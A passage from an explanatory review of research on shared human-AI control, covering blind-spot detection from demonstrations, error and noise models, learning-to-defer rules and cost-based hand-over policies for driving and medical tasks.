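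The method uses forests partly because the labels are so noisy. If mismatches cluster around ambulances, a forest can learn the pattern and apply it to ambulance states that aren't in the recordings. Errors scattered across ordinary traffic have no such pattern, but according to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the model can still use them as evidence that the person sometimes slips. That evidence favours giving the agent control wherever the forests detect no blind spot.

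### The driver who never met a truck

The labels for human blind spots depend on how the clone behaves in the simulator, but the simulator has many trucks and the demonstrations have none. The truck entries are "no" in every demonstration, so training with a penalty leaves their weights at zero. In a simulator state with a truck, the clone therefore predicts the same action as it would if the truck weren't there. If that action leads to a crash, the agent's Q-values show a large loss, and the person gets a blind-spot label even if she is good at driving around trucks.

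This caused no trouble in the experiments, because the simulated person had also trained in a world without trucks and had the same defect as the clone. For a real person, the label is justified only if we assume that she drives where she is comfortable. If she chose the roads, the lack of trucks is some evidence that she avoids them and handles them badly, but it is no evidence of either if the engineers happened to record her on a road that bans trucks.

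When demonstrations leave a robot uncertain, it can ask for more. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that identifies the features the robot is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that target them. In simulated tests with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, these requests improved the robot's estimate of the person's reward. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest, as future work, letting the agent guide the collection of demonstrations.

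*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity. If someone leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry, she may be unable to lift it or may prefer to do something else. The method describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities. After each shared task, the program draws 500 candidate lists, plans how the team would have done the task under each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It credits the partner with an ability if more than half of the lists kept so far include it. An extended version compares what happened with up to 50 different plans for each list, since people with the same abilities can do a task in different ways.

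Both versions were tested on recordings of 15 people, who each played 15 games of Overcooked with certain actions blocked. The original version got 46% to 75% of the ten abilities wrong, depending on which actions were blocked, and the extended version got 27% to 39% wrong. This is a large improvement, but the original version's results were very poor. Two of the three kinds of player lacked three of the ten abilities, so a program that marked every ability as present would have got 30% wrong for them. The extended version got 29% and 27% wrong, which is only slightly better.

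This method requires a known goal and assumes that the partner plans towards it, so it isn't a black-box model. Unlike a cloned policy, a list of abilities carries over to new tasks. Tisnikar and colleagues found that even accurate lists don't predict what a partner will do when several strategies work equally well. Their lists also can't represent a driver who is able to change lanes near a truck but does so at the wrong moment.

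### Slips and private knowledge look alike

Another problem is that Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an action mismatch as a difference between the agent's action and the clone's prediction, even for states where the person's real action is on record. A clone that always outputs the most likely action will miss random slips. Suppose the driver should stay in her lane in light traffic, and does so on four steps out of five. The clone learns to predict "stay" every time. The agent stays too, so there is no mismatch, and none of her slips gets a label.

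Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show how strong this smoothing can be. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as the experts. *Transcendence* (2024) reports a similar effect in chess, where models trained on human games in effect take a majority vote among the players and can outplay all of them.

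Voting doesn't remove errors that the experts share. Similarly, a clone of one driver will remove her scattered slips but keep the mistakes she makes every time. The clone is therefore useful for finding blind spots, but it undermines the rule meant to catch slips in the demonstrations. Sampling actions from the clone's predicted probabilities would restore roughly the right number of slips, though not in the states where they happened.

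Using the recorded actions would bring the real slips back but cause a different error. The noisy detector, for example, picks up only 30% of ambulances. If the driver pulls over for an ambulance in 100 recorded steps, the detector is active in about 30 of them. In the other 70 or so, her action differs from the agent's and no missing feature is active, so the rule would count these good decisions as mistakes. The clone avoids this only because it doesn't receive a signal for those ambulances either, so it predicts ordinary driving. Her good reactions disappear from the analysis along with her slips. In either version, the method can't distinguish a slip from a sensible response to something that isn't on the feature list.

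### Testing for what only the person knows

Outcomes can help to tell them apart, because a sensible response should lead to better results and a random slip shouldn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Let $X$ be the features available to an algorithm, $\hat Y$ the expert's prediction and $Y$ what actually happened. The null hypothesis is that the expert adds nothing to the features:

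$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

The hypothesis to test is that the expert's prediction adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical features, swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair with probability one half, and repeats this many times. If the expert has no extra information, the shuffled records should be about as accurate as the real one. If almost all of them are less accurate, the expert is probably using information that isn't in the features.

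The test was applied to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were correct in 55% of cases. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was correct in 60%. The rule admitted 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the doctors admitted 99%. By these figures, the doctors seem to add very little.

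The test, however, indicated that the doctors knew something that the score leaves out. It took 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. Most swaps made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or because both had the same outcome. Of the 44 swaps that changed the number of errors, 42 increased it and two reduced it, whereas guesswork would have produced a roughly even split. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

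Joint execution doesn't yet meet the requirements of this test. The 2019 demonstrations contain no outcomes, and few states will match on all 106 driving features. Alur and colleagues also warn that they don't consider decisions that affect the outcome, and a driver's actions constantly affect it. Engineers might come closer to meeting the requirements by asking the person to predict danger while the agent drives. Even then, a positive result would show that the person knows something extra, but not what it is or how useful it is.

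Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, directly measure the value of extra information. They estimate the payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from one side's decisions alone, then the payoff with the extra information, and take the difference. The extra information can be the other side's decisions or a single feature. In a deepfake-detection task, for example, knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's judgements than to the AI's, which suggests that people had made less use of it. This resembles the 2019 method's search for missing features, but it ranks features by how much they improve decisions rather than how well they predict someone's actions. It also requires known outcomes.

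Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra knowledge may still be useless for a particular decision. Suppose the agent must either carry on or pull over for a possible ambulance. Carrying on earns 1 if there is no ambulance, pulling over earns 5 if there is one, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The agent should pull over whenever the probability of an ambulance is above one in six. If that probability starts at 30% and the person's glance in the mirror raises it to 70%, she has supplied real information, but the agent would have pulled over anyway. If her glance lowers it to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 and pulling over only 0.25, so her information is worth 0.70.

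Shah and colleagues call this gain boundary regret, and proved that its expected value equals the value of consulting the person. They paired an AI model with five radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, radiologists who added more information generally added more value to the decisions. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed finding, this relationship disappeared. In the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated decision value about 97% of the time. The 2019 rule for demonstrations partly meets this standard because it counts only differences in action, but it gives a needless lane change the same weight as a missed ambulance.

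## Can random slips be told apart from systematic blind spots?

An outcome can show that the person made a mistake without showing whether she will repeat it in the same situation. Suppose a driver chooses badly on 10% of steps. If all these errors happen near trucks, the agent can drive near trucks and she can safely drive the rest of the time. If they are random slips, there are no particular situations for the agent to take over, and she has a 10% chance of error on every step she drives, which lowers the value of every hand-over to her.

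Random slips and a systematic blind spot can often both explain a short record. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that when the data are noisy, it may be impossible to tell whether someone has a blind spot and rarely slips, or has no blind spot and slips often.

### The Generative Error Model

That paper presents the Generative Error Model, which estimates blind spots and noise together. It uses "blind spot" in the narrower sense of a feature that the person can't observe, and it assumes that each action comes about as follows:

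1. A hidden vector $b$ has a 1 for every feature that the person can't observe and a 0 for every other feature.
2. The person perceives the true state without the features marked 1. Call what remains $o$.
3. She fills in the gaps, which gives an imagined state $\tilde s$. For example, a driver who can't see trucks may imagine an empty lane.
4. With probability $1-\eta$ she takes the correct action for the imagined state, and with probability $\eta$ she acts at random. The number $\eta$ is her noise rate.

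The program then works backwards from the recorded states and actions, $D$, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(b,\eta \mid D) \propto P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{\tilde s_i} P(\tilde s_i \mid o_i)\;\pi^*(a_i \mid \tilde s_i, \eta)$$

Here $\pi^*(a_i \mid \tilde s_i, \eta)$ is the probability of action $a_i$ for someone who follows the correct policy with noise rate $\eta$ and believes she is in state $\tilde s_i$. The formula sums over the states she might have believed she was in, because nobody knows which one it was. A combination of $b$ and $\eta$ scores well if it was plausible to begin with and makes the whole record likely.

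A simple driving example has one feature, "truck ahead", and two actions. Dropping back is correct when there is a truck ahead, and carrying on is correct otherwise. A driver who can't see trucks always imagines an empty road. A driver's noise rate, which is how often she acts at random, is either 10% or 40%. A random action is still the intended one half the time, so she takes an action she didn't intend 5% or 20% of the time. The designers think that one driver in ten can't see trucks, and that the two noise rates are equally likely. They then record one driver for five steps. She carries on each time, which is correct in the four states without a truck and wrong in the one with a truck.

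| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of this record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, 10% noise | 5% | 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 | 35% |
| Blind spot, 40% noise | 5% | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 | 15% |
| No blind spot, 10% noise | 45% | 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.041 | 17% |
| No blind spot, 40% noise | 45% | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.082 | 33% |

The two leading explanations, a blind spot with little noise and no blind spot with a lot of noise, are almost equally likely. More driving in ordinary traffic would help only a little. Even if it proved that her noise rate was 10%, it would raise the probability of a blind spot only from 50% to 68%. A second truck would be much more informative. If she carries on again, the probability of a blind spot rises to 86%, and if she drops back, it returns to the original 10%.

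### What happened in the gridworld and the kitchen

The first test used a program as the actor. It had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10-by-10 grid, but it couldn't see colour and treated every object as green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. With 100 data points, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the program could see an object's position but not its colour. The model's estimate of the rate of random actions was much worse, as the most likely value was 40%, the highest the model allowed.

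Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a high noise rate makes it easier to account for errors in the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because too high a rate also predicts slips that never happened. With four possible moves, a program with 10% noise makes an unintended move on about 8 steps in 100, and one with 40% noise on about 30. An observer who knew the intended moves could easily tell these two rates apart, so something else in the record probably looked like noise. For example, if an object is up and to the left, moving either up or left brings the program closer, but an observer who assumes that it always goes up first would mistake each move to the left for a slip.

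But even a poor estimate of the noise was better than none. The researchers tried a version that fixed the noise rate at 1%, and gave it data from a program that acted at random 30% of the time. This version wrongly attributed the random moves to extra blind spots. In the driving example, fixing the noise at 1% makes the chance of an accidental wrong action only 0.5%, so a single mistake near a truck raises the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 96%. A driver who sees trucks well but slips once would almost certainly get a false diagnosis.

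The second test involved real people in a mock kitchen. Participants had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory, with another minute to look at the menu after every five. Some recipes called for salt or sugar, which the researchers had made impossible to tell apart. The test produced 2,420 records of a state, an action and whether the action was an error. About 24% of the actions were errors. Mistakes with salt or sugar made up 7.23% of all actions, and other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient, 16.78%. The researchers attributed every salt or sugar mistake to the blind spot, although some participants may have forgotten the recipe.

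The model looked for up to three unrecognisable ingredients among 14, which gives 470 possible answers. It picked exactly the right pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. This is impressive given how many unrelated mistakes people made, but the model still got the full answer wrong for most participants. A hand-over rule would need to do better, or at least account for the remaining uncertainty.

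Fixing the noise at 1% again gave very poor results, because the model had no other way to account for forgotten ingredients. Fixing it at 20%, close to the true average, worked about as well as estimating it, or slightly better. So a reasonable guess may be enough if designers have one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reply that the true rate is rarely known in practice, and that estimating it allows for differences between people.

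Similar problems arise when inferring people's goals. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found that wrong assumptions about a person's skill distorted the estimate of what they wanted, and vice versa. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in gridworlds that assuming slightly too much randomness was safer than assuming too little. The same probably holds for blind spots when data are scarce, though assuming too much randomness can also hide a real blind spot.

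### The observer already knows the right answers

In both tests, the observer had the correct policy and a label for each error. The labels add nothing to the calculation, because anyone who knows the true state and the rules of the task can work out whether an action was acceptable. Without the correct policy, however, the model can't predict what the person would have done if she had seen everything.

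In joint execution, designers have a policy like this only for the simulator. They could ask the person to drive in the simulator and apply the model to the results. On the road, the agent's policy ignores ambulances, so a model that treated it as correct would count a driver's sensible reaction to an ambulance as an error. The 2019 method for labelling mismatches avoids this by checking for features that the agent ignores, but it doesn't estimate a noise rate.

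Systematic errors that don't come from a missing feature are also a problem for the model. A driver who sees a truck and carries on gets the same diagnosis as one who can't see it, which is harmless when the only question is who should drive. But if a driver panics and brakes hard whenever she sees a truck, no imagined state makes that action correct, so the model can only treat it as noise. It would then predict that she slips everywhere, even though she is reliable on most of the road.

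In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no vector with a graded tendency to notice or ignore each type of object. Their modelled driver attends to objects based on these tendencies and on how much each object matters for the route, then plans as if nothing else were there. In one scene, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch but avoids another, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

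The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to estimate each driver's tendencies from 125 drives. They estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, although the penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. This is because parked cars mattered so much to the route that the simulated drivers usually noticed them, whatever their tendencies. A tendency that rarely affects someone's driving rarely causes errors, so estimating it poorly is less of a problem. But the tendency could still cause trouble on a new road where the danger is less obvious. Real drivers may also fail to notice the things that matter most, which the model is designed to make unlikely.

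### Slips and short-sighted plans

A driver may see everything and control the car perfectly but still make a mistake by not planning far enough ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes planning mistakes in a Bayesian theory of mind, a model of how people work out what others are trying to do. The person being modelled can temporarily confuse one goal with another, make a poor plan because she searches only a limited number of steps ahead, or carry out a good plan badly. In one puzzle, she uses a key on the first door she reaches and then has none left for the door that blocks her goal.

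People watched animations of such mistakes and guessed the character's goal. The model's guesses correlated with the average human guesses at 0.87 in the key puzzle and 0.86 in a task about spelling words with blocks. These results show that the model infers goals much as people do, but not how well it can identify the cause of a particular mistake.

Random slips are hard to tell apart from systematic blind spots when the mistake is brief. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have moved by accident. If she gets as far as the bus stop first, she probably forgot them. In the spelling task, a model with only random action errors matched people's guesses well even when the character had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because the character corrected these mistakes within one or two actions, so they looked like slips. Human observers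 noticed 81% of the mistakes in the key puzzle and 70% in the spelling task, but correctly identified action errors only 20% of the time. Designers who ask people to label errors should therefore expect them to be better at noticing mistakes than at identifying the causes.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how far ahead a person plans in each state. Their program learns one reward and several policies that plan different distances ahead, then learns which policies best explain the person's actions in each state. They tested it on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

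| Task | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | With state-dependent foresight | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 54.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 62.9% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

The figures measure how often each program's most likely action matched the person's. Some behaviour that the standard model could explain only as noise therefore depended on the state. Behaviour cloning, which doesn't model planning, still predicted actions best.

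The estimates of foresight also need caution. On the highway, Kim and colleagues measured how each person's planning distance changed with a vehicle ahead. When they retrained the model from different random starting points, the results agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28. A hand-over rule that used these estimates might rate a driver as untrustworthy near other vehicles after one training run and trustworthy after the next.

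### Comparing several people

If nobody knows the correct policy, another option is to infer it by comparing people of different skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person $i$ a skill level $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 that can vary with the state. The probability that she takes action $a$ is then

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

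where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. A person with skill 1 follows the correct policy, and a person with skill 0 acts completely at random. The program learns the skill levels and the correct policy together.

The identification problem also arises here, because the same behaviour can fit different levels of skill. Suppose there are three actions, and everyone moves left 90% of the time and takes each of the others 5% of the time. Everyone has perfect skill if the correct policy is to mix the actions in those proportions, but a skill of 0.85 if the correct policy is to move left every time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can rule out such alternatives under certain conditions, including that it already knows which skills each state requires.

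To test skill that varies by state, the researchers used three simulated demonstrators, each an expert in one of three tasks and almost entirely random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, so the program combined their strengths. However, the researchers didn't check the estimated skills against the true ones in this test. Like the Boltzmann formula, this one can't represent a driver who squeezes past every truck, because even at skill 0 her actions are merely random.

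In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow errors to follow a pattern. They treat each person's record as a mixture of a good policy and a bad one, in unknown proportions. The program first learns to predict who produced each state-action pair. If the most skilled people produced a pair unusually often, it probably came from the good policy. The program scores every pair on this basis, re-estimates each person's skill from the scores, and repeats.

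This procedure can separate the two policies correctly but mistake the bad one for the good one. The researchers fixed this by asking an expert to check a few pairs, and found that one check worked about as well as five. With six simulated demonstrators who followed the good policy between 10% and 90% of the time, the skill estimates were almost exact. When all six followed it only 5% to 15% of the time, the estimates were too high. In a simulated walking task, the worst demonstrator's skill was estimated at 18% instead of 5%.

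This is a big improvement on treating every error as random, but it doesn't show where a particular person's blind spots are. The method assumes that everyone shares the same bad policy and that people differ only in how often they follow it. If one driver mishandles trucks and another mishandles roundabouts, the model can't separate their weaknesses. It also can't be used with a single driver, because it learns by comparing people.

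### Showing someone the same situation twice

Designers can also change how they collect the data. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, secretly gave people the same choice twice, several minutes apart. Participants chose between two slot machines after seeing four payouts. If something about those payouts leads a person to choose the worse machine, she should choose it both times. If she chooses it at random with probability $p$, her two choices should differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% when $p = 0.3$.

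The 65 participants analysed fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that what people saw explained about 14% of the variation that the model would otherwise have treated as noise, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. The true share may be higher, since their method underestimated the size of this consistent component by about a third in simulated data. The remaining 86% is an upper limit on randomness, because it includes anything that changed between the two choices, such as where people looked or what they remembered from earlier games.

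These proportions may be very different for driving, but the design would suit a simulator, which can recreate a scene exactly. Engineers could show a driver the same truck twice and compare only her first action each time, because that action affects the states that follow. They could measure her consistency without knowing the correct action, but they would need to know it to interpret the result, since a driver who always drops back is just as consistent as one who always squeezes past.

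## How is it decided who acts, and does the method work?

For each state, the two random forests estimate the probability $p_a$ that it is in the agent's blind spot and the probability $p_h$ that it is in the person's. Under the hand-over rule that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used in 2019, the agent acts if $p_a \le p_h$, and otherwise the person does. They chose a simple rule to test how well the forests find dangerous states. They also mention alternatives, such as giving the agent control wherever it can cope, or keeping the number of hand-overs low.

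The agent could instead have been retrained on the demonstrations, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that learning where ambulances cause trouble can take much less data than learning how to drive around them. Retraining may also fail if the agent lacks the features it needs to represent the right behaviour.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Comparing probabilities makes sense if all errors are equally bad and hand-overs are free, but neither is true of driving. Let $L_a$ be the loss to expect if the agent makes an error in the current state, $L_h$ the loss if the person does, and $c$ the cost of switching, which includes the person's effort and the risk of a fumbled takeover. If the agent is driving and carries on, the expected loss is $p_a L_a$. If the person takes over, it is $p_h L_h$, plus $c$ for the switch. So the person should take over when

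$$p_a L_a > p_h L_h + c$$

With equal losses and free switching, this is the 2019 rule.

Suppose a faint sensor reading might be an ambulance, and a truck is two lanes away. The forests estimate the probability of a mistake as $p_a = 0.2$ for the agent and $p_h = 0.3$ for the person. Blocking an ambulance would mean a loss of 100, while the person's likely mistake, braking too hard near the truck, would mean a loss of 20. Switching control adds a loss of 5. The 2019 rule leaves the agent in control because 0.2 is less than 0.3. The cost-based rule gives the person control because the agent's expected loss is 20, while the person's is 6, or 11 including the switch. If the person were reading a phone and switching added a loss of more than 14, the agent should keep driving.

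The switching cost also prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth. Once the person is driving, the agent should take control back only when $p_h L_h > p_a L_a + c$. With $c = 5$, whoever is driving keeps control unless the other side's expected loss is lower by more than 5. Under the 2019 rule, control could change hands at every step if the two probabilities hovered around the same value.

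The cost-based rule needs inputs that the 2019 method doesn't fully supply. In simulator states, the agent's Q-values give an estimate of $L_h$, but they can't be used to estimate $L_a$ near an ambulance, because the agent ignores ambulances. The designers would have to supply that number. The probabilities must also be calibrated, so that about 20% of the states with a score of 0.2 are blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the forests by F1 score, which doesn't measure calibration.

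Both rules also consider only one step at a time. If the penalty for switching were 15 in the example above, a takeover wouldn't be worthwhile for one step, since the person's advantage is only 14, but it would be if the same risk lasted for two steps.

### The Catcher and Driving experiments

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their rule on two simulated tasks. In Catcher, a player at the bottom of the screen moves to catch falling fruit. Driving takes place on the three-lane highway with cars, trucks and ambulances.

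| | Catcher | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Left, right, stay | Left, right, stay in lane |
| Useful features | Position relative to the fruit, with 19 entries for each colour and each size | Current lane, and positions of the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances |
| Distractors | 20 texture features | 20 tree features |
| Missing from the agent's training | Differences in size | Ambulances |
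| Missing from the person's training | Red fruit | Trucks |
| Agent's blind spots | Large blue fruit | Ambulances nearby |
| Person's blind spots | Small red fruit | Trucks nearby |

The human in these experiments was simulated. In Catcher, it learned its policy by linear Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each action a weighted sum of the features and picks the action with the highest total. The method clones the person using logistic regression, where the most likely action is also the one with the highest weighted sum. The clone therefore had exactly the right form to copy this simulated human, but real people's decisions are unlikely to fit that form as well.

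The researchers compared their rule with three baselines. In one, the agent always acted, and in another, the simulated person did. The third was an "optimal hand-off" learner, which trained with rewards in the real-world version of the task. In each state, it learned one Q-value for letting the agent act and another for letting the person act. It could therefore look ahead, which the 2019 rule can't do. "Optimal" here means the best use of two fixed policies, so the learner can't do well in a state where both policies choose badly.

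The researchers then varied how the blind spots were divided between the agent and the person, while keeping the total the same. In both tasks, the 2019 rule earned almost as much reward as the optimal hand-off learner, and much more than either the agent or the person alone. This is a good result for a method that uses no rewards from outside the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues present the rewards only as graphs, so the gap between the rule and the optimal learner is hard to quantify. The simulated person made no random slips in these runs, but a separate test added them.

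In Driving, even the optimal learner earned less as the agent's share of the blind spots grew. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that these scenarios were harder. With several ambulances around the car, there may be no safe action for either the person or the agent, so recognising a blind spot doesn't help much.

A further test showed that the method's performance depends on removing distractors such as the red trees. With enough demonstrations, the full method matched the optimal learner in both tasks. A version that kept every feature gave the person full control, so it never did better than the person alone.

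These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the designers built the tasks to meet those assumptions. In Catcher, for example, a large red fruit would presumably confuse both the person and the agent, but the task doesn't include it among the blind spots of either. The experiments can't show how often the assumptions hold in tasks that weren't built to meet them.

### Deferring one decision at a time

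Many decisions don't affect the next case. A radiologist's reading of one X-ray doesn't change the next X-ray, so deciding who should read each one is much simpler than deciding who should control a car. Machine-learning researchers call this problem "learning to defer", where an AI system either answers or passes the case to an expert.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, assume very little about the expert. They need a set of past cases with the expert's answer $M$ and the correct answer $Y$, and they treat the expert as someone who answers each kind of case correctly with some fixed probability. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule for a case with features $x$ is to defer when

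$$P(M = Y \mid x) \ge \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right, and the right side is the chance that the most likely answer is right. If asking her costs $c(x)$, the left side must exceed the right by at least $c(x)$. This is the cost-based rule above with both losses set to 1. The expert may know things that aren't in $x$. The system doesn't have this information, but it can learn in which cases she tends to do better.

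To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The system spreads a total weight of 1 over all the answers, including "defer", and training minimises

$$-\log q_Y(x) - \mathbb{1}[M = Y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

Here $q$ is the weight on each answer, and $\mathbb{1}[M = Y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards weight on the correct answer, and the second rewards weight on "defer", but only when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, if the system can represent any function. Suppose the most likely answer is right 70% of the time and the expert 80%. Their weights at the minimum are 0.7/1.8 ≈ 0.39 and 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44, so the system defers.

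A more obvious approach is to train the AI system first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and defer to whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong with an example of two groups, for instance of patients. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, while the AI system can only separate cases with a straight line. If the system is trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and probably does badly on both. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

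The 2019 method can't gain in this way, because the agent's policy is already fixed when the demonstrations arrive. Specialising also has a drawback, since an agent that has learned to rely on the expert for most cases will do badly if the expert is away.

The assumption that a person's reliability stays fixed is doubtful for people who work long shifts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If an expert's accuracy changes over time, the best rule for deciding who acts changes too, and the same X-ray might go to the radiologist at 8 a.m. and to the AI system at noon.

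Mou and colleagues' system estimates the expert's current accuracy from her recent results. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward to the next one. The system did consistently better than ordinary learning to defer on image, chest X-ray and hate speech tasks. The experts were simulated, though in the image task their accuracy followed curves from real annotators. The system can check the expert only on the cases it gives her. Between those cases, it keeps using her last known result, so it may miss an improvement in her accuracy after a break.

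The penalty for asking, $c$, can also change. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes some questions to human experts who can handle only so many at once, so $c$ depends on the current queue. The same would apply to remote staff who look after many driverless cars.

### Learning the person's policy while sharing control

Driving needs a rule that takes account of what happens next. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, describe shared control as a decision process with two layers. At each step, the system first chooses a driver, either the person or the machine. That driver then picks an action according to their own policy, and the action changes the state. The total cost of a journey is

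$$\sum_t \big[\, C_{\text{road}}(s_t, a_t) + C_{\text{control}}(d_t) + C_{\text{switch}}(d_{t-1}, d_t) \,\big]$$

where $C_{\text{road}}$ is the cost of what happens on the road, $C_{\text{control}}$ is the cost of having driver $d_t$ in control, and $C_{\text{switch}}$ is the cost of changing drivers. The system minimises the expected total over the whole journey, so it can accept a switching cost now to avoid a crash five steps later.

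This model also treats the person as a black box. The system counts how often she takes each action in each state and assumes nothing about her goals. Unlike the 2019 method, it collects these counts while it is in use. It also keeps a margin of error around each estimate and plans as if the most favourable values within the margins were true. This leads it to give control to drivers whose behaviour it has little data on. For example, if it has no data on how she drives near a truck, it may well give her control near one to collect some.

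Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove a guarantee about the regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best switching policy for someone who knew both drivers and the road perfectly. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret after $T$ steps is at most on the order of

$$H\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a journey, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Four times as many steps only double this limit, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

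The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of driving. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues simulated 20,000 journeys of 10 steps on a road with about 1,875 states and three actions. For those numbers, the expression above comes to about 14.5 million. Hitting another car, the worst event in the simulation, carries a penalty of 10, so road penalties would total only 2 million even with a crash on every step. The theorem shows that the system will eventually learn, but evidence that it learns in reasonable time has to come from the simulations.

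In those simulations, the machine had trained on an empty road, and the simulated driver chose between lanes using noisy estimates of their penalties. The driver was therefore better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse on an empty road. The system learned to give the driver control as traffic increased, and did so less often when human control and switching were penalised. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with one team, but much better with ten drivers on similar roads, because it could pool what it had learned about the road while keeping a separate record for each driver.

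Learning from real crashes would be unacceptable, so a system like this would have to learn mostly in a simulator. The simulated person is also an easy test, because her noise makes her confuse similar lanes much more often than it makes her steer into a car. Finally, the model assumes that people drive the same way no matter how often control switches between them and the AI, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge is often false.

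### When a takeover might fail

All the rules so far assume that the person takes control whenever the rule selects her. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) allows for failed attempts, for example because the interface is slow. In its model, the person and the agent share the same costs. While the agent is in control, the person's attempt to override it succeeds with probability $p$, or with certainty if the agent also asks for a hand-over. The person's attempt has a cost of $h$, and the agent's request has a cost of $a$.

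Let $\Delta$ be the extra future cost of leaving the agent in control instead of the person. Compared with having the person in control for free, there are three options:

- Leave the agent in control, which costs $\Delta$.
- Let the person try to override, which costs $h + (1-p)\Delta$.
- Arrange a hand-over that both sides ask for, which costs $h + a$.

An override attempt beats doing nothing when $\Delta > h/p$, and it beats an arranged hand-over when $\Delta < a/(1-p)$. Both conditions can hold only if $p$ is above $h/(h+a)$, which is about 0.64 with Banik and Hovakimyan's values of $h = 0.35$ and $a = 0.2$. If the person's attempts succeed 70% of the time ($p = 0.7$), she should try to override when $\Delta$ is between 0.5 and 0.67. The agent should continue when $\Delta$ is below that range, and the two should arrange a hand-over when it is above.

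The theorem seems to contain a mistake for less reliable overrides, because the proof never compares an arranged hand-over with doing nothing. At $p = 0.4$, the theorem recommends an arranged hand-over once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.33. But this hand-over carries a loss of 0.55, so leaving the agent in control is better if $\Delta$ is 0.4.

In a simulated lane-keeping task, the worst-case cost was about 19% lower with the switching policy than with the agent alone. It was about 18% lower with the simulated person alone, so switching added very little. The simulated person was a fixed formula that corrected steering errors more strongly than the agent did, and it had no blind spots.

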